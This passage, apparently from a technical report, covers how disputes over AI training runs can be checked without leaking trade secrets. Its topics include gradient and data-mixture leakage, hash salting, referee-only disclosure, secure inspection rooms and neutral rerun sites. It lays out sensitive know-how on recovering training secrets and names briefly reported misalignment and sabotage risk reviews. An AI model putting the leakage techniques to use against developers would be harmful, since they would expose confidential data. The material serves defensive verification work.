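Pre-training uses much larger batches. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model with a hidden dimension of 16,384 and batches of up to 16 million tokens. Kalikman and colleagues warn that their signal fades once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension, and the largest of these batches have about a thousand times that many. None of these experiments suggests that anyone could read the text of such a batch from its combined gradient. The danger is greater for fine-tuning, which often uses small batches, and for any dispute that reveals the gradient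 of a small part of a batch before the machines add the parts together.

A trainer can also reveal a gradient without sending it. Adam updates its running average of gradients, *m*, by the rule *m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the gradient at step *t* and β is a constant, often 0.9. Anyone with the optimizer state from two successive steps can therefore calculate *g*ₜ = (*m*ₜ − β*m*ₜ₋₁)/(1 − β), up to rounding error. This includes a referee who receives the checkpoints from immediately before and after a disputed step.

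### What checkpoints further apart reveal

When two checkpoints are many steps apart, the attacker sees only the sum of the updates between them. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tested whether this sum is enough to find a substitute for the training data. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning and searched public text for passages whose gradients pointed from the earlier weights towards the later ones. A news classifier trained on 1,000 of these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data.

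The chosen text was hardly more similar to the real data than random text was. The team measured its distance from the real data as 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random text. A rival could use this method to copy some of the data's effect, but not to find out which documents the trainer used.

The data mixture, meaning the share of each kind of text, is itself an algorithmic secret. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated it from a base model and its fine-tuned version by measuring how strongly sample texts of each kind would have pushed the model along the path between the two. On BERT, an older language model, the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. On GPT-2 Small, the error was 10.4 points. The kinds of text were categories within one dataset, such as news topics, and the attacker had samples of each,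 so a mixture of web pages, code and books in a large pre-training run would be a much harder test.

In these experiments, points on a straight line between the first and last weights worked better for the attacker than the real intermediate checkpoints. For this attack, a trainer who reveals the weights at both ends of an interval therefore reveals most of what the attacker can use.

### What hashes alone give away

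A protocol could avoid these leaks by exchanging only hashes and opening nothing. Nobody can calculate a file from its SHA-256 hash, but the function uses no secret and equal files always have equal hashes, so anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Cryptographers distinguish a binding commitment, which the owner cannot change later, from a hiding one, which reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding, but it hides only data that nobody can guess.

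Equal hashes reveal that the underlying data is the same. Verde's graph includes operators that load the weights at the start of each step. If one of these operators has the same hash in the lists for two different steps, the weights it loads did not change in between, so the trainer has probably frozen part of the model and adapted only the rest. Similarly, if a trainer commits to each training document separately, repeated hashes reveal how many documents it repeated and how often, which is part of the data mixture.

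Some arrays are easy to guess even though they are huge. Adam's running averages, for example, contain only zeros before training starts. An observer who sees their hashes can find the size of each weight array in the model by hashing blocks of zeros of every plausible length and looking for matches.

Short items are the easiest to recover from their hashes. If a trainer publishes the hash of a settings file with a million plausible versions, an outsider who hashes each version would find the right one almost at once, since a single gaming GPU can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second. Verde's operator records are safer because most contain the hashes of large tensors that an outsider cannot predict.

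Hashes also let an observer, such as a rival or a copyright holder, test whether the training data includes a known document by hashing it and looking for a match among the trainer's hashes. The hashed text must match exactly, including how the trainer cleaned it and split it into tokens, but trying the common ways is quick because an ordinary server can hash a terabyte of text in under an hour. If the trainer publishes only the root of a Merkle tree, observers can't run this test until the trainer opens an entry in the tree. The proof for that document then includes the hash of the document next to it, which observers can also test.

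### Timing and message sizes

In the earlier example, the first round uses checkpoints the trainer has already saved, but the trainer must rerun 10,000 steps before it can send its hashes for the second round. If those hashes take 14 hours to arrive, each step takes about 5 seconds. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so an observer who also knows the batch size and the number of GPUs can estimate how many weights the model has.

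Hashing also takes longer for larger models. Arun and colleagues needed 15 seconds to hash 8 billion weights, about 2.5 seconds for 1 billion, and less than a second for 66 million. An observer who can separate this delay from other delays can tell the three models apart.

Encryption hides the messages' contents but not their length. An eavesdropper who sees a 62-kilobyte encrypted list of hashes can divide by 32 bytes per hash to get about 1,940 operators, which is as much as they would learn from the unencrypted list.

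### Salts and padding

The standard defence against guessing is a salt, a random value that the owner hashes together with the item. A secret 32-byte salt makes it infeasible to test guesses and adds very little computation to hashing a large array.

Bisection makes salts harder to use because two honest records must still produce equal hashes, so both need the same salts. The trainer can calculate each salt from a secret key, the step number and the item's position in the step. An unchanged array then gets a new hash at every step, and observers can no longer spot repetition. Anyone with the key can still test guesses, so the trainer can withhold it from the challenger and give it to a protected machine that does the rerun. To open one item, the trainer reveals only that item's salt.

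*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a related design for checking training with zero-knowledge proofs. A device records the traffic between the trainer's machines and publishes a hash of it for each step. A verifier who knows what such traffic usually looks like could check guesses against the hash, so the device adds a secret key to it. The protection assumes that the key never leaks from the trainer or the device.

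Their trainer also publishes the hash of a private description of the architecture and training procedure. The description contains a random seed, which would work as a salt if it were long and truly random. But researchers often pick memorable seeds, such as the 42 in Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, and these add almost no protection.

If every trainer pads its operator list to 65,536 entries with dummy records, the list is always 2.1 megabytes long, so its size doesn't reveal the number of real records. With salts, nobody can tell the dummies from the real records. Dummy steps can hide the length of the training in the same way. The parties could also search the Merkle tree from the top, comparing two hashes at each level. This takes 16 short rounds and shows an observer one path instead of the whole list.

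Padding time adds more overhead. To hide how long a rerun took, every trainer has to wait until a deadline long enough for the slowest permitted run, so a dispute with several rounds could last weeks. Padding also doesn't disguise an opened tensor, because whoever receives a matrix filled out with zeros can see where the zeros begin.

### Hiding the architecture

Arun and colleagues describe models in ONNX, a standard format with a shared list of operators. The trainer can then use common names instead of those of its own GPU routines, but the graph still reveals the architecture, in a form that any engineer in the field can read. Using ONNX can also slow training. Developers often merge several operators into one fast routine, which may add numbers in a different order and so produce slightly different bits. To keep the replay exact, the trainer must either train with the slower standard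 operators or list its special routine in the graph.

Keeping the whole graph private would hide more, but a Verde referee needs the graph to settle disputes about wiring. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues replace the referee's check with a cryptographic proof. They write that an outsider could then infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale of the model. However, their formal definition also makes public the length of the run and hyperparameters that include the training schedule. A trainer who wants to keep the schedule secret would need to move it into the private part of the definition.

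### Opening less, or opening it to a machine

Arun and colleagues note that the parties can split an operator into smaller ones as often as they like, so bisection can continue inside an operator. In the example matrix multiplication, each number in the result depends on one row of activations and one column of weights, 4,096 numbers each. A dispute over a single number in the result would therefore reveal 33 kilobytes instead of 235 megabytes plus the activations, and collecting the whole weight matrix would take 14,336 disputes instead of one. Splitting the sum that produces that number into single additions would cut the revealed data to a few numbers.

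Salts become essential at this level because without them, the hashes of the intermediate sums would reveal the numbers that the finer search was meant to protect. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a GPU can find it from an unsalted hash in less than a second.

The trainer can also reveal the disputed record and tensors only to a protected machine, which runs the operator and reports which party was right. A small device would be enough, since one operator needs at most a few hundred megabytes of memory for weights like those in the example, plus space for the activations. The challenger would still see the hashes and the position of the disputed operator, unless the machine also compared the two records internally.

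If the bisection stops at a whole training step, the operator list stays out of the transcript. The referee must then run the full step, which is the work Verde uses bisection to spare its weak referee. The extra computation matters less between rivals, because the second record has to come from a protected rerun anyway and the equipment for that rerun already holds the checkpoint, data and code. That equipment can skip bisection, rerun the whole interval, compare the final hash with the trainer's commitment and release a single bit.

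However, a single bit doesn't show what caused a mismatch. A faulty chip can silently change a number in the middle of a run, and the resulting hash mismatch looks the same as one caused by deliberate fraud. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling the two apart as an open problem. A trainer accused on the basis of one bit would want to find the faulty step. It can do this by running the bisection on its own premises, but it would then have to convince the challenger of the result without showing the step.

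## Showing the secrets to the referee alone

The simplest way to keep a checkpoint, data and code from the challenger is to show them only to the referee. The referee reruns the disputed interval, compares the result with the trainer's commitment and tells the challenger which side was right. This approach, referee-only disclosure, needs no special hardware or cryptography, and auditors and regulators have long handled company secrets in much the same way.

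Showing the secrets to the referee alone differs from publishing them or showing them to the challenger's cleared experts. Publication, which Gensyn chose for Open-1B, lets anyone repeat the check but leaves nothing secret. The cleared experts are outside lawyers and hired specialists who act for the challenger but promise not to tell it what they saw. They can look for faults that the challenger suspects but a referee might not think of.

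A trainer could also split the material among several referees so that none of them holds all of it. This works well for separate questions, so one referee could check data licences while another checks electricity bills. It works badly for a rerun, because the weights, data and code have to be in one machine at the same time unless the referees use computationally intensive cryptographic methods that work on shares of the data. If each referee instead reran a different interval of the training, each would still receive the training code and a complete checkpoint.

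The case for referee-only disclosure rests on four premises:

1. The referee needs the material to reach a verdict.
2. The referee will not pass it on.
3. Safeguards can stop the referee from storing or remembering more than the verdict requires.
4. The challenger will believe a verdict when it cannot see the evidence.

The last two pull against each other, since a referee who keeps nothing has nothing to show a challenger who doubts the verdict.

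### What the referee needs to read

The referee's computer needs everything that goes into the rerun. Even Verde's referee, which runs a single operator, needs the whole program. The person running the computer needs to see much less. They would learn little from reading 8 billion weights, and they can load a checkpoint, start the rerun and compare two hashes without looking inside the file.

The code is different, because a dishonest trainer could supply a program that skips the training and loads a stored copy of the expected result, and the hash would still match. The trainer could also hide a second source of data in the code that reads the batches. The referee has to read the code closely to rule out both tricks. So for people, the first premise holds mainly for the code and settings, which are also the secrets a person can most easily remember.

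The claim in dispute determines what else the referee must read. A referee can check how much computing a run used from the size of the model and the number of tokens, but someone has to search the data to check that it contained nothing from a particular publisher.

EU law limits requests in a similar way. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, itself or through independent experts, under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. Neither article mentions rerunning training, so a provider could argue that access to the finished model is enough.

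### Whether the secrets stay with the referee

Article 78 also obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. But EU trade-secret law permits some disclosures that expose wrongdoing, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements. In a dispute between states, the trainer would want to know which countries' regulators have signed.

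The Act protects some public bodies' technical documentation more carefully than companies'. When a police or immigration authority develops certain high-risk systems itself, the documentation must stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or a copy.

A legal duty deters deliberate leaks but does little to prevent accidental leaks or break-ins. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, often holds developers' secrets. In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes protecting them with six levels of secrecy, codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and training in which colleagues ask new staff awkward questions. Even small hints can reveal an algorithmic secret, and METR warns that staff can give something away through a calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or by confirming that they do *not* have access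 to a model.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, an attacker stole a key from a researcher's badly secured server and used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models over three weeks. In May, while hackers were probing METR's systems, METR accidentally put a query tool online with a bug that gave access to unpublished data, including some outputs from sensitive models. It took the tool down for a few days, then restored it without noticing the bug, which an outside researcher later found. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive data. The exposed outputs were one level below its most sensitive category, which includes information about architectures and training processes.

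These near misses show the risk a trainer takes when a referee holds copies of its secrets. Leading laboratories try to defend their secrets against foreign intelligence services, and few referees can match those defences. A referee who works for several rivals is an especially attractive target. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a single break-in might have exposed secrets from all four.

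### Rooms, machines and notes

If the referee visits the trainer and takes no copy away, the risk from a break-in at the referee's offices falls. Courts hearing copyright suits against AI developers have approved detailed rules for such visits. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a protocol that both sides agreed to and a federal magistrate judge in California adopted. It allowed representatives of authors suing OpenAI to inspect the company's training data in a secure room, on a computer disconnected from all networks.

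The authors included Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. According to Futurism, the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and visitors could not bring in electronic devices or copy any of the data. TechStory adds that they had to sign non-disclosure agreements and typed their notes on a computer in the room. At the end of each day, they moved the notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives supervised.

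Other courts have taken a similar approach. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that in The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. In a later case, a court ordered an AI developer to produce a training dataset and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal.

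All of these rules govern disclosure to the challenger's cleared experts, not to the judge alone. Judges sometimes read documents privately, mostly to decide whether a party has to hand them over, but they rarely decide the main question using evidence that one side has not seen in any form. The authors could not inspect the data themselves, but their representatives could search it for the authors' books and take only notes out of the room.

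Applied to a referee's visit, the rules would protect some secrets much better than others. Nobody can write down 8 billion weights by hand, and a ban on copying text protects most of the data. But a learning-rate schedule fits in one line of notes, and an expert could memorize it. The supervised transfer also carries a risk for the inspectors. If the trainer's staff can read the notes, they learn which suspicion the inspectors are pursuing.

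Since nobody can erase a person's memory, courts restrict what people do afterwards. The federal court for the Northern District of California has a model order for patent cases that bars anyone who sees a rival's most confidential technical material from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. It also bars a competitor's current and former employees from serving as experts. An agreement on reruns could forbid a referee's staff to work for competing laboratories for a similar period. A two-year ban would outlast many algorithmic secrets, but it would deter many of the people skilled enough to do the job and would be hard to enforce across borders.

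A referee who works on the trainer's machines also risks having its work erased or altered. In November 2024, The New York Times and the Daily News told a court that their lawyers and experts had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the results from one of the machines it had provided. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folder structure, and it blamed a change to the system that the newspapers had requested. A referee could detect alterations by taking away a hash of its working files each day. A hash can't restore deleted files, so the referee also needs a copy that the trainer cannot erase, perhaps on a locked drive that stays in the building.

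### Whether outsiders will believe the verdict

METR's recent work at Anthropic tested the fourth premise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

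From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models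 About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

Outsiders could still dispute the part based on benchmark scores. That analysis put the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders had much less evidence for judging METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because some of that evidence was secret. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

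Even so, the access gave outsiders information they could not have found for themselves. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

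Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds. But neither of them was in a dispute with Anthropic. A laboratory accused of cheating, or a government that suspects it of cheating, has much more reason to doubt a verdict it dislikes.

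The terms of access also affect how much a verdict proves. In the pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of their information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. If a trainer in a dispute over training could withdraw silently once it saw the check going badly, challengers would hear only favourable verdicts, which would prove very little.

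METR's terms have since become stronger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes the terms that Anthropic announced in October, under which the company has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified without revealing the hidden information. One of the categories is model architecture, so even under these terms Anthropic could withhold evidence central to a dispute over training.

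A rerun is in one respect easier to believe than an assessment like METR's, because two honest referees will get the same answer. METR's team had to interpret ambiguous evidence and was not unanimous, whereas the final hash of a deterministic training run either matches the commitment or does not. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute, and that safety standards cannot rest on opaque judgement. A claim about a deterministic training run is far more structured, but the challenger still has to trust that the referee ran genuine training code on the right data.

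### Answering evidence that only one side can see

The main objection to referee-only disclosure is that a party cannot answer evidence it cannot see. Suppose the referee announces that the rerun matched, but the program also read a file outside the committed dataset. An engineer working for the challenger might have noticed this, but never saw the program. The trainer knows all the evidence and can point out any mistake that harms its case. Even an impartial referee will therefore tend to correct errors that hurt the trainer and miss errors that help it.

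Cleared representatives can restore some of the balance. In some British national-security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the excluded person. After seeing it, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. The same restriction would weaken the challenger in a dispute over training, because its own engineers know best what a trick would look like. The challenger can partly make up for this by giving its representative precise questions in advance, such as whether the program opens any file that is missing from the Merkle tree. The trainer's secrets are then safe only if the representative, whom the challenger chose and pays, does not reveal them.

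Reasoned summaries expose less. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even when the evidence stays secret. The referee could write a summary listing the commitments it checked, the interval it reran, the software versions, the final hash and anything it could not examine. The challenger could then object, for example, that the referee had tested the wrong interval or had never checked where the data came from.

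The referee should write the summary, or at least compare it with the original. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the evaluators could see exactly what readers would miss. A summary can still reveal secrets, because software versions and step numbers can hint at the recipe, and METR found that some of the November redactions were hard to describe without giving away what they hid.

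A second referee can repeat the check instead of relying on the first one's account. Mowshowitz suggested something similar for METR's assessment when he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and obtain the full report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Deterministic training is well suited to this because the second referee can rerun the same interval from the same committed files, without the first referee's notes or copies.

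This works only if the trainer still has the files. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books in 2022, before any copyright suit against it, and later gave "non-use" as the reason. When it then claimed that its reasons were legally privileged, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that it could not claim good faith while withholding the evidence about its good faith, LegalReader reports. An agreement on reruns could apply the same principle by requiring the trainer to keep all committed files until the time for a second check has passed and counting missing files against it. The referees could then delete their own copies promptly.

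If two referees each overlook a hidden trick one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it one time in a hundred. The real improvement is likely to be smaller, because both get their code and data from the trainer, and a trick that fools the first may well fool the second. Each new referee is also another outsider who has read the training code. If the challenger insists on choosing the second referee, as a rival government probably would, the trainer is in effect showing its secrets to the challenger's cleared expert.

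## Rerunning the step at a neutral site

Several proposals leave the rerun to machines rather than a human referee, because the parties can wipe or destroy a computer but cannot make a person forget a training recipe. The machines are at a neutral site, a data centre that neither side controls alone. The trainer brings in the checkpoint, data and code, the machines repeat the disputed step, and only the verdict leaves the site.

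### Four versions of the idea

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could check that nobody breaks agreed rules on large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the chips' owner would have to show which training run had produced it. Owners would refuse to hand over their data and weights for this check, and zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow. Shavit therefore proposed a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, disconnected from any network and powerful enough to rerun short pieces of training.

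Three later reports develop the idea for agreements between states. Baker and colleagues keep Shavit's name for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it a mutually trusted data centre, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a neutral, mutually verified data centre. In all four works, a "Verifier" is both challenger and referee. The works differ mainly in how they divide control of the site.

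| Design | Who supplies the chips | Who operates them | Who guards the exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Left open, but both sides must trust them | A third party, or both sides jointly | Left open; the trainer checks that the cluster cannot communicate |
| Baker and colleagues | The challenger | The challenger, while the trainer watches | The trainer |
| Scher and Thiergart | Left open; the site may need new kinds of chip | On-site staff with little outside contact | Left open, with a limit on outgoing data |
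| Harack and colleagues | Left open; both sides inspect them | A neutral state or an international body | Both sides, each with a veto |

### One rerun from start to finish

Suppose the trainer published a hash of its weights and optimizer state after every step, and the challenger disputes step 634,218. The trainer then has to bring only the state just before that step, the batch and the code to the neutral site. If it didn't save that state, it can recompute it from an earlier checkpoint on its own machines, since the published hash would expose any change.

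Both sides inspect the site before any secrets arrive. This is easier in a new building, and Harack and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to check every inch of an existing one. The inspectors then leave behind cameras and other sensors that can detect tampering but not what the chips are calculating. The two sides also agree on the program that loads the files, compares the hashes and reports the verdict. The training code is harder to agree on, because it is one of the trainer's secrets, so the challenger cannot simply read it.

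The trainer's files travel on encrypted drives, and the decryption key travels separately. Harack and colleagues add that the trainer can encrypt this key so that only one particular machine at the site can use it. A thief who stole both the drives and the key on the way still could not read the files.

Staff then cut the machines off from the outside. In Shavit's procedure, the challenger supplies the hashes that the trainer committed to earlier, the trainer supplies the files, and the cluster checks that the files match the hashes. It then loads the checkpoint, runs the step and compares the result with the next recorded state.

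Shavit expected small hardware differences to make two honest runs produce different results, so the cluster would accept any result within a set distance of the recorded one. If training is deterministic, the cluster can compare hashes instead.

The cluster then reports only whether the trainer passed or failed, and in Shavit's plan a failure leads to an investigation. The operators should repeat a failed step on other chips before they erase anything, since a faulty chip at the site could have caused the mismatch. The signal can be very simple. For one-bit judgements by human assessors at such a site, Harack and colleagues suggest flags that observers can watch from far outside the building.

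Finally, the operators destroy their copies of the trainer's files. Shavit wanted the cluster to have no permanent storage, so that the files would exist only in memory that loses its contents without power. Proving that a machine has erased everything is difficult, but drives are cheap enough to crush after each dispute. Harack and colleagues would also let either side wipe or destroy every memory device on the site at any time, in case someone attacks the building. The trainer would lose little, because it still has the originals. But a trainer that expects to fail the check could use this right to stop it, so the agreement would have to specify how to treat a rerun that one side cut short.

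### An inner and an outer room

Baker and colleagues make the most specific proposal for who should control the site. The challenger, which mainly fears a false verdict, would provide, secure and operate the computers in an inner room. The trainer mainly fears a leak, so it or someone it trusts would control an outer room around the inner one.

From the outer room, the trainer's side can block cables and radio signals. It might block the radio signals with a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops electromagnetic waves. Its guards search the operators for storage devices as they leave. Its supervisors watch the operators work and check that the screens show only what they should.

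The challenger must never get its machines back after use, even though it paid for them, because a chip with hidden permanent memory could carry weights out of any cage. The trainer would want to keep the equipment on the site permanently or destroy it.

The verdict has to pass through the trainer's room, where the guards could change it. To prevent this, the challenger can prepare two long random codes, one meaning "match" and the other "no match", and give the trainer only their hashes. The machine releases one of the codes at a time fixed in advance. The guards hash it and let it out only if the result matches one of the two hashes, which limits the output to a single bit. They cannot swap it for the other code, because they don't know that code. If they hold back the verdict, the agreement can count that as a failure.

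### How much computing one step takes

One training step of a model with 405 billion weights and a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, at six operations per weight per token. An H100 GPU performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so 128 of them would finish the step in just under 13 minutes. Meta trained a Llama model of this size on up to 16,384 H100s and needed about 6 seconds per step.

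The site needs 128 chips for their memory as well as their speed. To continue the run exactly, it needs the weights in 32-bit precision and both of Adam's running averages, which together make a checkpoint of about 4.9 terabytes. During the step, the chips also hold the gradients and a 16-bit working copy of the weights, which brings the total to 6.5 to 7.3 terabytes. The 128 H100s have 10.2 terabytes of memory in total, and the activations have to fit into what remains. The batch is only about 64 megabytes.

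Hashing could take longer than the step. At the speed Verde reports, one processor would need about 38 minutes to hash the checkpoint, and the cluster has to hash it before and after the step. Splitting the checkpoint among the site's machines would cut this to a few minutes. Exact arithmetic could also slow the step. If the step ran at a fifth of normal speed, as Open-1B's training did, it would take about an hour.

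These times are short because the dispute concerns a single step. Rerunning 100 steps at full speed would take 21 hours, and 1,000 steps almost nine days. If the trainer saved and committed to checkpoints only every few thousand steps, a single dispute could occupy the site for weeks. For random checks, the main burden is data transfer. Checking 300 randomly drawn steps would give a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated 1% of its steps. The computing would take less than three days, but the trainer would have to deliver about 1.5 petabytes of checkpoints.

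The chips are a modest expense for a state. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 128 of them would cost $3.8 million. A model ten times as large would need about ten times as many chips to hold it, and with the same batch size the step would still take 13 minutes. The site should keep inspected spares, because AI chips often fail and both sides would have to watch every replacement.

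### Adding in the same order on fewer chips

A site with 128 chips can get matching hashes only if it adds numbers in the same order as the thousands of chips in the original run. At its largest scale, Meta's run divided 16,384 GPUs into 128 groups of 128. Each group processed its own share of the batch, and the groups then added their gradients together. A neutral site can do each group's work in turn, splitting the calculations among its chips as the original group did, which reproduces all the sums within each group.

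The sum across the groups is harder. Many systems add gradients in a ring, in which each slice of the gradient starts at a different group. With four groups, the first slice might be added in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. A site that calculates the groups' gradients one at a time, starting with group 1, must keep group 1's part of the second slice until it has added the other three. The simplest solution is to store all 128 gradients and add them up at the end. In 32-bit precision, that takes 207 terabytes of storage, which the operators must later wipe or destroy.

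If the trainer had added every slice in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 from the start, the site would need only one running total of 1.6 terabytes. The trainer's choice of software, made long before any dispute, therefore determines how practical the rerun is. Gensyn fixed this order for Open-1B, but that model is about 250 times smaller than Meta's.

### Whose chips to use

An exact match is easiest to get on the type of chip the trainer used, so Shavit suggests building one trusted cluster for each type. But the challenger may not trust that type of chip. If the trainer's country designed the chips, they could contain a backdoor that helps a false record pass.

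Baker and colleagues propose several checks for this case. The trainer could convert its code to run on the challenger's own hardware, and for a deterministic program the results would have to be identical. Few training programs could pass this test. The challenger could also emulate the suspect chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing. With the same computing power, the 13-minute step would take almost three months. Emulating a few randomly chosen operations from the step would be more realistic.

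The challenger can also limit what a bad chip could do. Even if it has to use the trainer's type of GPU, it can combine the GPUs with processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts. If it finds a flaw, it could have a small number of repaired chips made, whereas fixing the same flaw in the trainer's own data centres would mean replacing the whole stock.

If the two sides inspect the hardware in turns, whichever side handles it last can tamper with it. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a shared facility where engineers from both sides test equipment together. But they doubt that anyone can fully inspect a finished leading-edge chip. Checking it properly would mean monitoring the companies that design and manufacture it, which guard their own trade secrets.

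Scher and Thiergart make the same point about the whole supply chain. Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Intel or another supplier could have introduced a weakness. Outsiders can check processors with open designs, but these are far slower. They think building a cluster both sides trust might take years of joint work, but acknowledge that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips.

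Layered security helps the trainer more than the challenger. A chip that secretly collects weights is of little use to a spy if no signal or hardware leaves the room. But isolation does not stop a chip from calculating a false result, so the challenger still has to compare results from different kinds of hardware.

### Bribery and hidden transmitters

A guard or operator could take a bribe. Baker and colleagues reply that the trainer already accepts this risk in its own data centres. That is a reasonable answer for their design, in which the trainer chooses the guards, but it is less convincing for a site run by a third country, whose government could order the staff to cooperate. Wherever the site is, its staff are more people who could sell the secrets.

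Scher and Thiergart would reduce the risk by using on-site staff who have limited contact with the outside. Harack and colleagues consider much stricter rules for human assessors who have seen secret material, up to years of living and working in isolation, but think these would be unworkable in most cases. Operators who only load drives and start programs see far less secret material, so searches at the door and supervised screens may be enough for them.

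Hidden transmitters are harder to rule out, because a sealed room still needs electricity and cooling. Sixteen servers with eight H100s each can draw about 160 kilowatts, and all that heat has to leave through pipes or ducts that pass through the cage. Sound can carry information, and so can power use. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the chip encrypts its memory. The trainer should therefore control the power lines as well as the doors, and smooth the current before the host can measure it.

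Complete isolation also makes the site hard to monitor. Both sides want live evidence that nobody has tampered with the equipment, but the cameras and sensors need a way to send that evidence out. Harack and colleagues leave this problem unresolved for a fully isolated site. A wired site could allow a few specified signals to leave, but someone might misuse the cable.

### Moving the weights at all

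The trainer may object to taking the secrets off its premises. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could come to regard its model weights and code as some of its most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues also wrote that no existing civilian AI data centre was believed to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state.

The host country could also seize the building. Harack and colleagues suggest placing it in a country that is not closely aligned with either side, and spreading the work over several sites so that no host can demand concessions by threatening to shut one down. However, each additional site also needs inspection and guards.

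They also suggest doing the training itself at the neutral site, so that the checkpoints would already be there when a dispute began and the weights would not have to be moved. The trainer would then have to keep its most valuable computers, and its only copies of the newest weights, where a foreign government could seize them. Harack and colleagues count this as a partial advantage, since a state with so much to lose is less likely to abandon the agreement. A state that fears the agreement could suddenly break down would consider it a disadvantage.

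Shavit hoped for checks that leave most of the computation in the trainer's own data centre. The challenger could ask for additional checkpoints between two recorded ones, and the trainer would calculate them there. The neutral cluster would only have to examine the answers, so it would not need enough chips for large-scale training. It would still have to handle secret weights, and Shavit left open which questions only an honest trainer could answer.

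### How close such a site is

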